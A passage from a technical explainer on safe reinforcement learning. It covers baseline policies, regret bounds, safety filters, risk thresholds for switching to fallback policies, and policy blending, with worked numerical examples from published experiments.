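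Yang, Wu and colleagues also show that a very simple method, Budget-Exploration, achieves this order of regret. It runs the baseline policy for a fixed number of episodes, then switches permanently to an ordinary learning algorithm. An engineer must know $D$ to use it, but rarely does, because $D$ depends on the best policy. A second version estimates the surplus as it runs, much as CUCRL2 does, and its regret differs only by a constant factor.

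The proven bound on extra episodes also depends on the proof. Garcelon and colleagues' upper bound for fixed-length episodes had $H^5S^2A$ where the new one has $H^3SA$. In the example, this makes the one-off term 128 million instead of 64,000, or 2,000 times larger. An upper bound only guarantees that the number of extra episodes is no higher, so a large bound may come from a loose analysis or a slow algorithm.

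### When every episode must be safe

Saving up doesn't help when each episode must meet the limit on its own. Li and colleagues note that the lower bound still holds because this requirement is stricter. Baseline episodes remain useful for the data they provide. The number of extra episodes then depends on how much data an algorithm needs before it can show that another policy is safe.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave an algorithm for this case, OptPess-LP. Safety is a separate cost here, with a safety budget $\xi$ per episode. The engineer supplies a baseline policy $\pi_b$ with a known expected cost $c_b$ below $\xi$, and the slack is $\kappa_c = \xi - c_b$. Before each episode, OptPess-LP applies the following rule, where $\bar{V}_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of a policy's cost and $\bar{V}_r$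 an optimistic estimate of its reward:

$$\pi_k = \begin{cases} \pi_b & \text{if } \bar{V}_c^{\pi_b} \ge \dfrac{\xi + c_b}{2} \\[2ex] \text{the policy with the highest } \bar{V}_r \text{ among those with } \bar{V}_c \le \xi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line applies the pessimistic estimate to the baseline policy. This policy is known to be safe, but the algorithm may not yet have enough data to confirm it. Until it does, there may be no policy that passes the test in the second line.

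Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no episode's policy has an expected cost above the safety budget. For large $K$, regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{H^3}{\kappa_c}\sqrt{S^3AK}$$

apart from logarithms. An algorithm can therefore stay safe in every episode and still have regret that grows only as $\sqrt{K}$.

The guarantee gives little indication of how long the first stage lasts, and this turned out to matter. OptPess-LP, the overcautious earlier method mentioned in connection with coverage, stayed with the baseline policy for long stretches. Bura and colleagues implemented it themselves and report that Liu and colleagues published no experiments with it.

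One test problem was media streaming. A base station sends packets to a device whose buffer holds up to 20. At each of 10 steps, the station chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. The aim is to keep the buffer from running empty, and the safety budget allows an average of 5 uses of the fast service per episode. The baseline policy uses it once per episode on average.

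These numbers make it possible to work out how long the first line of the rule applies. The midpoint between the baseline policy's cost and the safety budget is 3. Since the true cost is 1, the pessimistic additions over 10 steps have to total less than 2. OptPess-LP adds $(1 + HS)\sqrt{Z/n}$ at each step, where $n$ is the number of visits to that state-action pair at that step. The problem has 21 states, so $1 + HS$ is 211. The factor $Z$ is a logarithm that comes to about 33 for a run of 100 million episodes and a 5% chance of failure. The condition is then

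$$10 \times 211 \times \sqrt{\frac{33}{n}} < 2$$

and $n$ has to be about 37 million. A state-action pair gets at most one visit at a given step per episode, so the baseline policy would have to run for at least that many episodes before the learner had its first turn. An engineer could have found this out in a few minutes with pen and paper, and the same check is worth making for any switching rule that depends on proven confidence ranges.

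### Optimism about the model as well

Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimistic cost and adds more optimism. Its cost estimate is the one given earlier, with a penalty of $\sqrt{L/n} + H\beta_p$ for state-action pairs that the data cover poorly. The optimism has two parts.

The first is a bonus for rarely visited pairs. DOPE minimises an objective cost, but in terms of reward the estimate is

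$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \frac{3H}{\kappa_c}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n(s,a)}} + \frac{H^2}{\kappa_c}\,\beta_p(s,a)$$

In the streaming problem, $\kappa_c$ is 4. The two bonus terms therefore have weights of 7.5 and 25, while the corresponding terms in the cost penalty have weights of 1 and 10. The bonus has to be this large because the pessimistic cost can rule out the best policy. When that happens, DOPE can only run a more cautious policy, such as a blend of the best policy and the baseline policy. The bonus makes the chosen policy's estimated reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward, and the proof of the regret bound depends on this.

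The second part is optimism about the model. DOPE keeps a range for every transition probability and chooses a policy together with whichever model in those ranges gives the best result. If the data are compatible with a delivery probability between 0.6 and 0.95, DOPE may plan with 0.95. OptPess-LP plans only with the average observed so far.

Bura and colleagues make the cost penalty large enough to prevent an optimistic model from making a dangerous policy look safe. They prove that replacing the optimistic model with the true one raises a policy's expected cost by at most the part of the penalty that covers uncertain transitions. So if a policy's penalised cost under the optimistic model is within the safety budget, its true expected cost is too, with high probability.

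DOPE also starts with the baseline policy, for a number of episodes of the order

$$K_0 \approx \frac{S^2AH^4}{\kappa_c^2}$$

After that, its planning problem always has a solution. This alone would not rule out a deadlock, because the baseline policy might be the only solution. Bura and colleagues also show that there is always a permitted policy that can reach every state-action pair the best policy uses, though it may have only a small chance of reaching some of them.

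In the streaming problem, $K_0$ is about 551,000 episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling the slack cuts it to a quarter, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 16.

Their theorem, published in 2022, assumes finitely many states and a baseline policy whose cost is known and below the safety budget. With high probability, DOPE never runs a policy that exceeds the safety budget in expectation, and its regret is at most of the order

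$$\frac{SH^3}{\kappa_c}\sqrt{AK}$$

This improves on OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, or about 4.6 with 21 states. With the streaming numbers, the bound is roughly $7{,}400\sqrt{K}$. But regret can never exceed 10 per episode, or $10K$ over $K$ episodes, so the theorem's bound is tighter than this limit only after about 551,000 episodes.

In both theorems, the slack divides the term that grows with $K$, so the learner's losses from a tight limit keep growing with $K$. In the lower bound of Yang, Wu and colleagues, the slack appears only in the term that does not grow with $K$. At least for limits on reward, a learner can meet a strict limit in every episode without the growing loss. StepMix, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, does this by blending the two policies, and its loss from the limit does not grow with $K$.

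Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP, OptCMDP and AlwaysSafe, averaging the results over 20 runs. OptCMDP is optimistic and has no pessimistic cost, while AlwaysSafe tightens the constraint by a rule of thumb. For DOPE and OptPess-LP, they computed a baseline policy by finding the best policy for a fifth of the safety budget.

Another example, besides streaming, is a small problem with three states in a circle. At each of 6 steps, the agent moves on or stays put. Staying adds the state's number to the objective and uses one unit of a safety budget of 3. For this problem, $K_0$ is only about 4,000 episodes.

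On both problems, OptCMDP had low regret but broke the constraint, while the other algorithms kept to it. DOPE's regret grew linearly while the baseline policy ran, then slowed to square-root growth. OptPess-LP took much longer to reach square-root growth on the circle problem, and on the streaming problem its regret was still growing linearly at the end. AlwaysSafe, which only works on the circle problem, did not reach square-root growth in the episodes shown.

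Bura and colleagues also varied the baseline policy and found that less cautious baselines gave modestly lower regret. They conclude that the exact choice of baseline is not crucial, but they tested only policies that were optimal for some safety budget. An engineer's existing controller may be much worse than these.

The DOPE paper credits the improvement over OptPess-LP to double optimism, but part of it may come from smaller penalties. OptPess-LP multiplies its penalty by the total number of states. DOPE's penalty depends on how variable the observed transitions are, so a next state that never occurs adds only a term that shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. In the streaming problem, the buffer can only gain a packet, lose one or stay level, so at most 3 of the 21 states can come next. The two experiments don't separate the effect of smaller penalties from that of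 more optimism.

Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for engineers who don't have a safe policy but know that one exists and roughly how far below the safety limit it would stay. The algorithm starts with a stricter limit than necessary and relaxes it as data accumulate. It allows some violations, but with high probability their total stays below a fixed amount however long training continues. This total is net, so an episode below the limit can offset one above it, which may be acceptable for energy use but not for collisions.

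### Beyond a table of states

Formulas that contain the number of states $S$ are useless when the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles, which cannot be listed in a table. An alternative is to describe each state-action pair by $d$ numerical features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Yang, Wu and colleagues show that the lower bound then has the same form, with $d^2H^3$ in place of $H^3SA$. With 10 features and 10 steps, $d^2H^3$ is 100,000, whether there are twenty states or twenty million. Their upper bound has $d^3H^4$ instead, which is 100 times larger in this example, so the number of extra episodes needed is uncertain over a wide range. The guarantee also requires rewards and transition probabilities to be exactly linear in the chosen features.

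*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* does not use a model. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, stores every episode and estimates a new policy's reward by off-policy weighting of whole episodes instead of single actions. It caps the weights so that a few unusual episodes cannot dominate the estimate. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate and applies the same kind of test as before, with the baseline policy as the alternative.

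The 2023 paper proves that the regret from baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with $K$, even with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes that small changes in a policy's parameters have small effects on its reward, and that every policy under consideration overlaps sufficiently with the ones that produced the data. If the old policies never turn left, no weighting of their episodes can show what happens on a left turn. The overlap assumption therefore excludes much of the coverage problem, although policies with some randomness in every action can help to meet it.

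COPTIMIST's limit also applies only to the running total. SOOPER explores using a learned model, with a cautious policy as a backup. It combines a regret bound with safety throughout learning in continuous systems.

### When each new policy needs approval

Where someone has to approve each new policy, as with medical treatments, the number of policies matters as well as the number of episodes. DOPE computes a new policy before every episode once its baseline phase is over, so 100,000 further episodes could require 100,000 approvals. CUCRL2 needs fewer approvals because it keeps each policy for a whole phase.

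This number has a lower limit. Bai and colleagues proved in 2019, for problems with finitely many states, that an algorithm that makes at most $HSA/2$ changes to its policy has linear regret in the worst case, meaning that it keeps losing reward at a constant rate. They count a change each time the policy switches to a different action for one state at one step of the episode, so a single revision can contain many changes. The limit exists because a learner has to try the available actions in each situation to find the best one, and trying a different action means changing the policy. With $H = 10$ steps, $S = 20$ states and $A = 4$ actions, the threshold is 400 changes.

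Not many more are needed, because later algorithms achieve square-root regret with about $HSA\log\log T$ changes, where $T$ is the total number of steps and each new policy counts as one change. In the same example, a run of a million steps needs about 2,100 new policies, again ignoring constants, and a run ten times as long needs only about 120 more. Approving 2,100 policies is much less work than approving one per episode, but at one day per approval it would still take almost six years.

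These results concern learning without a safety limit. Updating less often can conflict with a limit on the running total, because each untested policy runs for longer and so needs a larger surplus before it starts. Suppose a new policy could earn up to 3 less per episode than the limit requires, and it will run for 1,000 episodes before the next review. It needs a surplus of 3,000, which the baseline policy takes 6,000 episodes to build with a slack of 0.5 per episode. If vetting in simulation can show that the shortfall is at most 0.5 per episode, 1,000 baseline episodes are enough.

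## Setting the switching rule

An engineer can rarely change how many states a problem has or how good the existing controller is, but can usually choose when that controller takes over. How much this choice matters depends on whether a safety filter lowers the performance the learner can eventually reach or only delays reaching it, which is disputed. Oh and colleagues trace the view that filters lower eventual performance to a series of earlier papers on safe learning, and aim to refute it for filters that intervene only where necessary.

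### The perfect-filter theorem

Their 2025 theorem applies to the hard rule against failure states. It uses $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. For example, if a car cannot swerve and needs 12 metres to stop, it is in $\Omega^*$ when it is 15 metres from a wall but outside it at 10 metres, even though it has not hit anything yet.

An action is safe if every state it might lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. With $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the safe actions in state $s$, a perfect filter $\phi$ turns each proposed action $a$ into an action $\phi(s,a)$ such that

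$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ whenever } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The first condition makes the filter safe, and the second makes it as permissive as a safe filter can be by requiring it to leave every safe action unchanged.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the learner may propose anything, and the next state and the reward are those of the action that the filter lets through:

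$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

If the car's learner proposes full throttle near the wall and the filter brakes instead, then from the learner's perspective, full throttle near a wall slows the car down.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, that the environment does not change over time, and that a perfect, unchanging filter exists. It makes three claims:

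1. The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with discounted rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the filtered process, the same policy run through the filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

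The first claim follows by induction, because the system starts in $\Omega^*$ and every action the filter allows keeps it there. The second claim holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, with fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply to it.

The third claim rests on the equation that the best value must satisfy. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes each step of delay shrink a reward, the best value is the highest that any single action can give, counting its reward and the discounted value of where it leads. In the filtered process the learner chooses among all actions, while in the original problem a safe policy may choose only among the safe ones. But the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe action available, so both choices cover the same set of executed actions:

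$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\right] \right\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s,a\right] \right\}$$

The two problems therefore have the same equation for the best value. That equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the best values are equal.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on the two driving tasks described earlier, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The learner trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The simulating filter, which looked up to 100 steps ahead, allowed no violations in any run on either task. The filter that relied on a learned safety estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. One was the same learning algorithm with episodes that ended at a violation,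 and the other was constrained policy optimization, a standard method that trains against a safety budget.

Learners with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of the two unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the learner with the simulating filter had a clearly higher final return than all the others, even after constrained policy optimization had trained for much longer.

These experiments support the first claim more directly than the third. Nobody knows how much reward the best safe policy would get on these tasks, so the learner could match the other methods and still fall short of it. The learner's step count also excludes training for the filter, whose fallback policy took 2 million steps in simulation, 20 times as many as the learner took on the goal task.

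### Delay and ceiling

The theorem concerns the limit of training, which may take a long time to approach. Its second claim assumes that the learner still visits the states and actions it needs when the filter is on, so the coverage problem applies here too.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that shows how large the delay can be. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach goals while avoiding unsafe areas. A learner trained with a filter reached an average return of 7.0, compared with 17.0 for a learner trained without one. The 17.0 is not a fair target, because that policy broke the safety rule in 91% of its test episodes. But when Zhang and colleagues added their filter to the same policy after training, it reached 13.3 and broke the rule in only 0.2% of episodes.

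So the filter allowed a return of at least 13.3, but the learner trained under it had reached only about half of that. This suggests that the shortfall came from slow learning rather than a limit on what the filter permits. Zhang and colleagues also attribute it to harder exploration. Training without the filter, however, led to 31,450 violations instead of 706.

Real filters are imperfect, so they can also impose a true ceiling on performance. If a filter wrongly forbids some safe actions, the argument behind the third claim still works, but it leads only to the best policy the filter permits.

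Suppose a goal is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. A 5-step route is then worth $0.9^5 = 0.59$ and a 10-step detour $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. If the filter blocks the short route even though it is safe, no learner can do better than 0.35, however long it trains, which is a loss of 41%. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the two routes are worth 0.95 and 0.90, so the same mistake reduces the value by only about 5%. If the short route is unsafe, blocking it loses nothing, because the detour is then the best that any safe policy can achieve.

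Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different filters. An engineer can find out which case applies by training a policy in simulation without the filter and then switching the filter on, as Zhang and colleagues did. A high return shows that the filter allows a good policy, but a low return is harder to interpret because the policy was not trained with the filter.

### A threshold on predicted risk

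Nobody can compute $\Omega^*$ outside small or well-modelled systems. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) instead uses a learned risk estimate and a threshold, and several later methods build on it.

It starts from recorded data that include violations. For navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a simulated arm had to lift one block without toppling others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained a violation. A neural network learns from the records to estimate the risk of an action:

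$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $c$ is 1 in a state that violates the constraint, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. The fallback policy learns to choose actions with low estimated risk, and takes over when the estimated risk of the learner's proposed action exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Training continues to update both the risk estimate and the fallback policy with new data.

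Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images, it had 3 times as many, over three runs. The earlier methods often completed a similar number of tasks, so much of the advantage came from fewer violations. Recovery RL did much worse without the recorded data, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance on the block task.

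The threshold is a probability only if $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1. The discount gives distant violations less weight, so it also determines how early the rule can fire. A violation certain to happen in $k$ steps has an estimate of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$, and the fallback policy takes over once this exceeds the threshold. The table applies this to four of the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose, assuming an accurate estimate.

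| Task | Discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | Threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First navigation task | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Lifting a block | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |

The thresholds for the surgical robot and the first navigation task both give five steps of warning before a violation that is certain to occur, even though the surgical robot's looks six times stricter.

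The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for the threshold. If the fallback policy needs 8 steps to steady a robot and the discount is 0.9, the threshold has to be below $0.9^8 = 0.43$, or the fallback policy will start too late. The lower limit is the network's usual estimate for safe states. If that estimate is about 0.1, any threshold below it puts the fallback policy in control for most of the episode.

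A higher discount gives earlier warning, but it can also raise the background level. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when the discount was too high, raised estimates spread so far from the obstacles that it was hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

Within these limits, choosing a threshold means trading reward against safety. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold on one navigation task, both violations and reward fell. Thresholds also don't transfer well between tasks. For the filter with the learned safety estimate, Oh and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task, even with the same car. Such a search is easy in simulation, but on a real machine every value that turns out to be too lax causes real violations.

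If violations still happen, the log can help narrow down the cause by showing which policy was in control. In Recovery RL's block task, the fallback policy was already in control for more than 95% of violations. It either took over too late or could not prevent them, so a lower threshold or a better fallback policy might help. On the surgical robot, the fallback policy was not in control for any of the violations. The risk estimate was too low to trigger a switch, so it needs more recorded examples of violations near the places where these occurred.

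### Whose safety to predict

A risk estimate depends on an assumption about who acts next. Zhang and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a beginner learning to drive. After running off a narrow road several times, the beginner concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, avoids them, and never learns to drive on them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could practise there safely.

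Suppose the beginner leaves the road on 40% of attempts, the expert would do so on 1%, and the expert takes control when the predicted chance of leaving the road exceeds 20%. If the prediction assumes the beginner keeps driving, the beginner isn't allowed to drive. If it assumes the expert takes over after the next action, the beginner can drive until the car is so close to the verge that even the expert would fail more than 20% of the time.

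The first rule can also lead to the deadlock described earlier. Even if practice on wider roads cuts the beginner's true failure rate on narrow ones to 5%, the alarm can keep the estimate at 40%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the second rule permits every action the first permits when the fallback policy is the safest possible. No other policy has a lower risk from any state, so an action that passes the test with another policy in control also passes with the fallback policy in control. The argument also applies to Recovery RL as Thananjeyan and colleagues define it, where the estimate is for the learner and the fallback policy acting together.

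They get a stronger result for environments without randomness. A **dead end** is a state from which every policy eventually fails. Outside the dead ends, the safest fallback policy has a risk of exactly zero. If failure always follows within $H$ steps of entering a dead end, an action that leads into one has an estimated risk of at least $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^H$. Any positive threshold up to that value blocks every step into a dead end and nothing else. With a discount of 0.9 and $H = 10$, any positive threshold up to about 0.35 works. This filter meets both conditions of the perfect-filter theorem.

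Their experiments used five simulated navigation tasks. For the four harder tasks, the table shows each learner's average return after training and the number of violations during training.

| Task | Return, no filter | Return, Recovery RL | Return, dead-ends method | Violations, no filter | Violations, Recovery RL | Violations, dead-ends method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 3,330 | 92 | 86 |
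| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 |

On the first three tasks, the dead-ends method earned far more than Recovery RL and had fewer violations. Neither method did well on the last task, the four-legged robot described above. The fallback rates are consistent with these results. When Zhang and colleagues fitted each filter to the same finished policy on PointGoal1, Recovery RL's filter used the fallback policy on 55% of the steps, and the dead-ends filter used it on 28%.

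Part of the gain has other causes. The dead-ends method keeps its filter fixed during training, which gives the learner a stable environment, whereas Recovery RL's filter keeps changing. The two methods also learn from recorded data differently. When Zhang and colleagues gave Recovery RL a training procedure closer to their own, it became considerably less cautious but remained more cautious than the dead-ends method.

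Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) found the opposite in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which compared three switching rules on a simulated robot that had to reach targets among obstacles. The best rule predicted the safety of a policy that acted at random. A rule based on the distance to the nearest obstacle came second. The rule that predicted the fallback policy's safety came last, with less reward and more violations than the other two.

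Wang and colleagues report that, unlike the random policy's estimate, the fallback policy's estimate did not fall evenly with distance from an obstacle. This is probably because a policy that learns to avoid obstacles collects little data near them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using 2 million recorded steps, half of them from random actions, and keeping only the last 100 steps before each violation. The fallback policy's safety may be the right thing to predict, but estimating it requires many examples of near failure, which have to come from another policy.

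A fixed filter can also raise false alarms that are never corrected: if the recorded data make a safe state look dangerous, the filter flags that state for the whole run, because nothing the learner does can change the estimate. The estimate is therefore worth checking before training starts, for example by running the fallback policy from flagged states in simulation and counting how often it recovers.

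A rule that predicts the fallback policy's safety can also fail when outcomes are random, a case the proof about dead ends leaves out. Suppose each of the learner's actions has a 1% chance of causing a failure, and the fallback policy would be perfectly safe after any action that doesn't. The rule predicts a 1% risk at every step, so with a threshold of 2% it never intervenes, yet the chance of at least one failure over 100 steps is 63%. A rule that predicts the learner's own safety would count those later risks. SOOPER deals with the build-up of risk by tracking the cost over a whole episode.

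### Widening the permitted region

When the switching rule depends on which situations the fallback policy can recover from, a better fallback policy gives the learner more room to explore. Recovery RL offers some evidence that the quality of the fallback policy matters. It compared a fallback policy that reacted directly to the current state with one that planned ahead using a learned model, and the planning version did much better on the two block-lifting tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for errors in the risk estimate.

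Several fallback policies can cover more situations than one. Suppose a car at a certain speed needs 25 metres to stop in front of an obstacle but only 15 metres to steer around it. If the only fallback policy brakes, the rule has to switch to it when the obstacle is 25 metres away. Adding a policy that steers lets the learner keep control for another 10 metres and collect data there.

Rabiee and Safari (2025) build on this idea in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RLBUS, uses several backup policies to identify a region in which the system can always stay safe. Hand-designed policies often make this region too small, so RLBUS trains an additional backup policy by reinforcement learning to enlarge it. On a simulated inverted pendulum, the learner explored a wider range of states and performed better, with no safety violations during training. A pendulum has very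 few state variables, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a walking robot.

An engineer who has neither a good fallback policy nor a simulator can try to learn the filter itself. Dyna-SAuR, from Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data from the system. It repeats four steps:

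1. It trains a set of models on all the data so far to predict how the system moves, with their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty.
2. It trains a filter entirely inside these models. The filter earns 1 for every step on which the system is safe and the prediction is certain, and a large penalty when either condition fails.
3. It trains the learner with this filter on, using simulated and real steps.
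4. It adds the real steps to the data and starts again.

Early on, the models' predictions are uncertain outside a small region, so the filter keeps the learner close to what the data already cover. As more data come in, that region grows and the next filter can be less strict.

The filter draws a boundary through the possible actions and replaces any forbidden action the learner proposes with the nearest permitted one. If the action is a single torque between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number $u$, also between −1 and 1. The sign of $u$ determines which end of the range is forbidden, and its size is the share of the range ruled out. With $u = 0.25$, the learner may use any torque from −0.5 to 1, and with $u = 0.9$, only torques from 0.8 to 1.

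This makes it possible to reward permissiveness directly. The filter learns to maximise its expected safety score minus a small penalty on the size of $u$, so it restricts the learner only where doing so improves the score. The weight on that penalty partly replaces a threshold. If it is too large, the filter will give the learner more freedom even where that is dangerous.

Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than with established safe methods, on a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated two-legged walker. The learner performed as well as the other methods or better. The result depends on how well the models estimate their own uncertainty, because the filter treats any confident prediction as true. The permitted region can also stop growing early, as it did for the robot that lengthened its stride a few centimetres at a time.

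### Rapid alternation

A switching rule can trap the learner at the boundary even with a sensible threshold and a good fallback policy. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle. The learner drives towards the target until the risk estimate crosses the threshold. The fallback policy then backs the robot away until the estimate drops, and the learner drives forward again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, and Wang and colleagues saw the robot get stuck even after both policies had finished training.

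The two policies conflict only when the task leads towards the danger. If the robot is between the obstacle and the target, the fallback policy moves the robot towards the target and may even speed up learning.

One remedy is a separate condition for returning control to the learner, as on the A1 robot. For example, the fallback policy could take over at a tilt of 15 degrees and keep control until the tilt drops below 8 degrees. This slows the alternation between policies, but it also raises the fallback rate, and a learner whose policy has not changed will return to the boundary. AutoSafe avoids an abrupt switch by blending the two policies' actions.

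Wang and colleagues instead change what the learner wants, by adding a term to its reward:

$$\hat{r} = r + \alpha\, f\big(Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big)\, \langle a, a^F \rangle$$

The function $f$ rises smoothly from near 0 where the risk is low to near 1 where it is high, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The last factor is the dot product of the learner's action and the fallback policy's, which is positive when they point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. If the fallback policy would back away from an obstacle, driving at the obstacle reduces the learner's reward but driving sideways does not, so the learner has a reason to try going around.

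Wang and colleagues tested the learners with the fallback policy switched off to see what they had learned. The better of two versions of the extra reward cut the average cost from 8.0 to 4.3 and lowered the average reward only from 23.7 to 22.2. A learner trained without any fallback policy had a cost of 15.8. During training, with the fallback policy on, the extra reward helped much less, raising reward per unit of cost by about 4%. The switch was still needed, because learners trained with the extra reward alone had more violations during training.

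These figures show that the learners were safer, but they don't measure how often control switched between the learner and the fallback policy, so we can't tell how much the extra reward reduced the switching. A large $\alpha$ could also backfire, because the learner gets a bonus for agreeing with the fallback policy where the risk is high and might stay near the boundary to collect it.

### Training the learner to work with its filter

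A learner may also come to avoid its filter's corrections without any extra reward for doing so. In the filtered decision process, these corrections are part of the environment's dynamics. If a correction slows the learner down, it receives less reward, so ordinary learning will steer it towards actions that the filter does not change.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this effect in a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a filter for each robot against an opponent that tries to make that robot fail. It then fixes the filters and keeps them on, both while training the playing policies and in real games. A robot that runs at the sideline loses time when the filter turns it, so it has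 an incentive to choose a different path.

In simulation, S2C had the highest win rate against eight other safe learning methods, with 3,900 games for each pairing. It was also the hardest to exploit: its strongest opponent gained less against it than the other methods' strongest opponents gained against them. The other methods' robots sometimes lost because they ran off the field or fell in the middle of a turn. Wu and colleagues also tested S2C on a real robot against a human player.

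The perfect-filter theorem also extends to such games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can improve by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can improve in the real game by changing to another safe policy. The guarantee does not cover an opponent that is willing to crash.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how much this adaptation can help. On CarGoal1, the policy trained without a filter scored 8.2 after they added one, while the policy trained with the filter from the start scored 15.4. Training with the filter from the start also gave better results on three of the other four tasks. On the remaining task, the four-legged robot, the filter slowed exploration so much that the policy trained without it did better. For a task like that, it may be better to train in simulation without the filter first and then continue training with it, though Zhang and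 colleagues did not try this.

Ordinary learning gives the learner no incentive to avoid corrections that don't reduce its reward. A car that loses no reward when the filter brakes for it may never learn to brake. That is harmless as long as the filter stays on, and the perfect-filter theorem assumes that it does. If the learner will ever have to act without the filter, it needs an explicit penalty for corrections, like the one that let the simulated quadrotor keep its performance after the researchers removed its filter.

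## Blending the two policies instead of switching

A switching rule gives the learner either full control or none, which can lead to the deadlock described earlier. Blending gives the learner a small share of control from early on and a larger share as evidence in its favour builds up. This share can be a fraction of the episodes, of the steps within an episode, or of each action.

### A share of the episodes

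Suppose the baseline policy earns 6 per episode, which the engineer knows from years of use, and every episode must have an expected reward of at least 5.5. The learner could try an exploratory policy, but its pessimistic estimate is only 3. Because 3 is below 5.5, a switching rule runs the baseline policy, and it will do the same in every later episode until the estimate rises to at least 5.5.

Now suppose a random draw before each episode picks the exploratory policy with probability $\rho$ and the baseline policy otherwise. The expected reward is high enough if

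$$3\rho + 6(1-\rho) \ge 5.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho \le \frac{6-5.5}{6-3} = \frac{1}{6}$$

The learner can therefore explore in one episode out of six. If the new data raise the pessimistic estimate to 4, the exploratory policy's share grows to a quarter, and at 5 to half. From 5.5 upwards it can run in every episode. If rewards cannot be negative, even a policy about which nothing is known has a pessimistic estimate of at least 0, so randomisation breaks the deadlock by letting it run in one episode out of twelve.

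EpsMix, one of two algorithms Li and colleagues published in 2023, works this way, but it also uses a pessimistic estimate of the baseline policy's value instead of taking that value as known. If this estimate is 5.7 instead of 6, the learner's share falls from 17% to about 7%. If it is below 5.5, EpsMix runs only the baseline policy until the estimate improves. An engineer who knows the baseline policy's value could use it and skip this stage.

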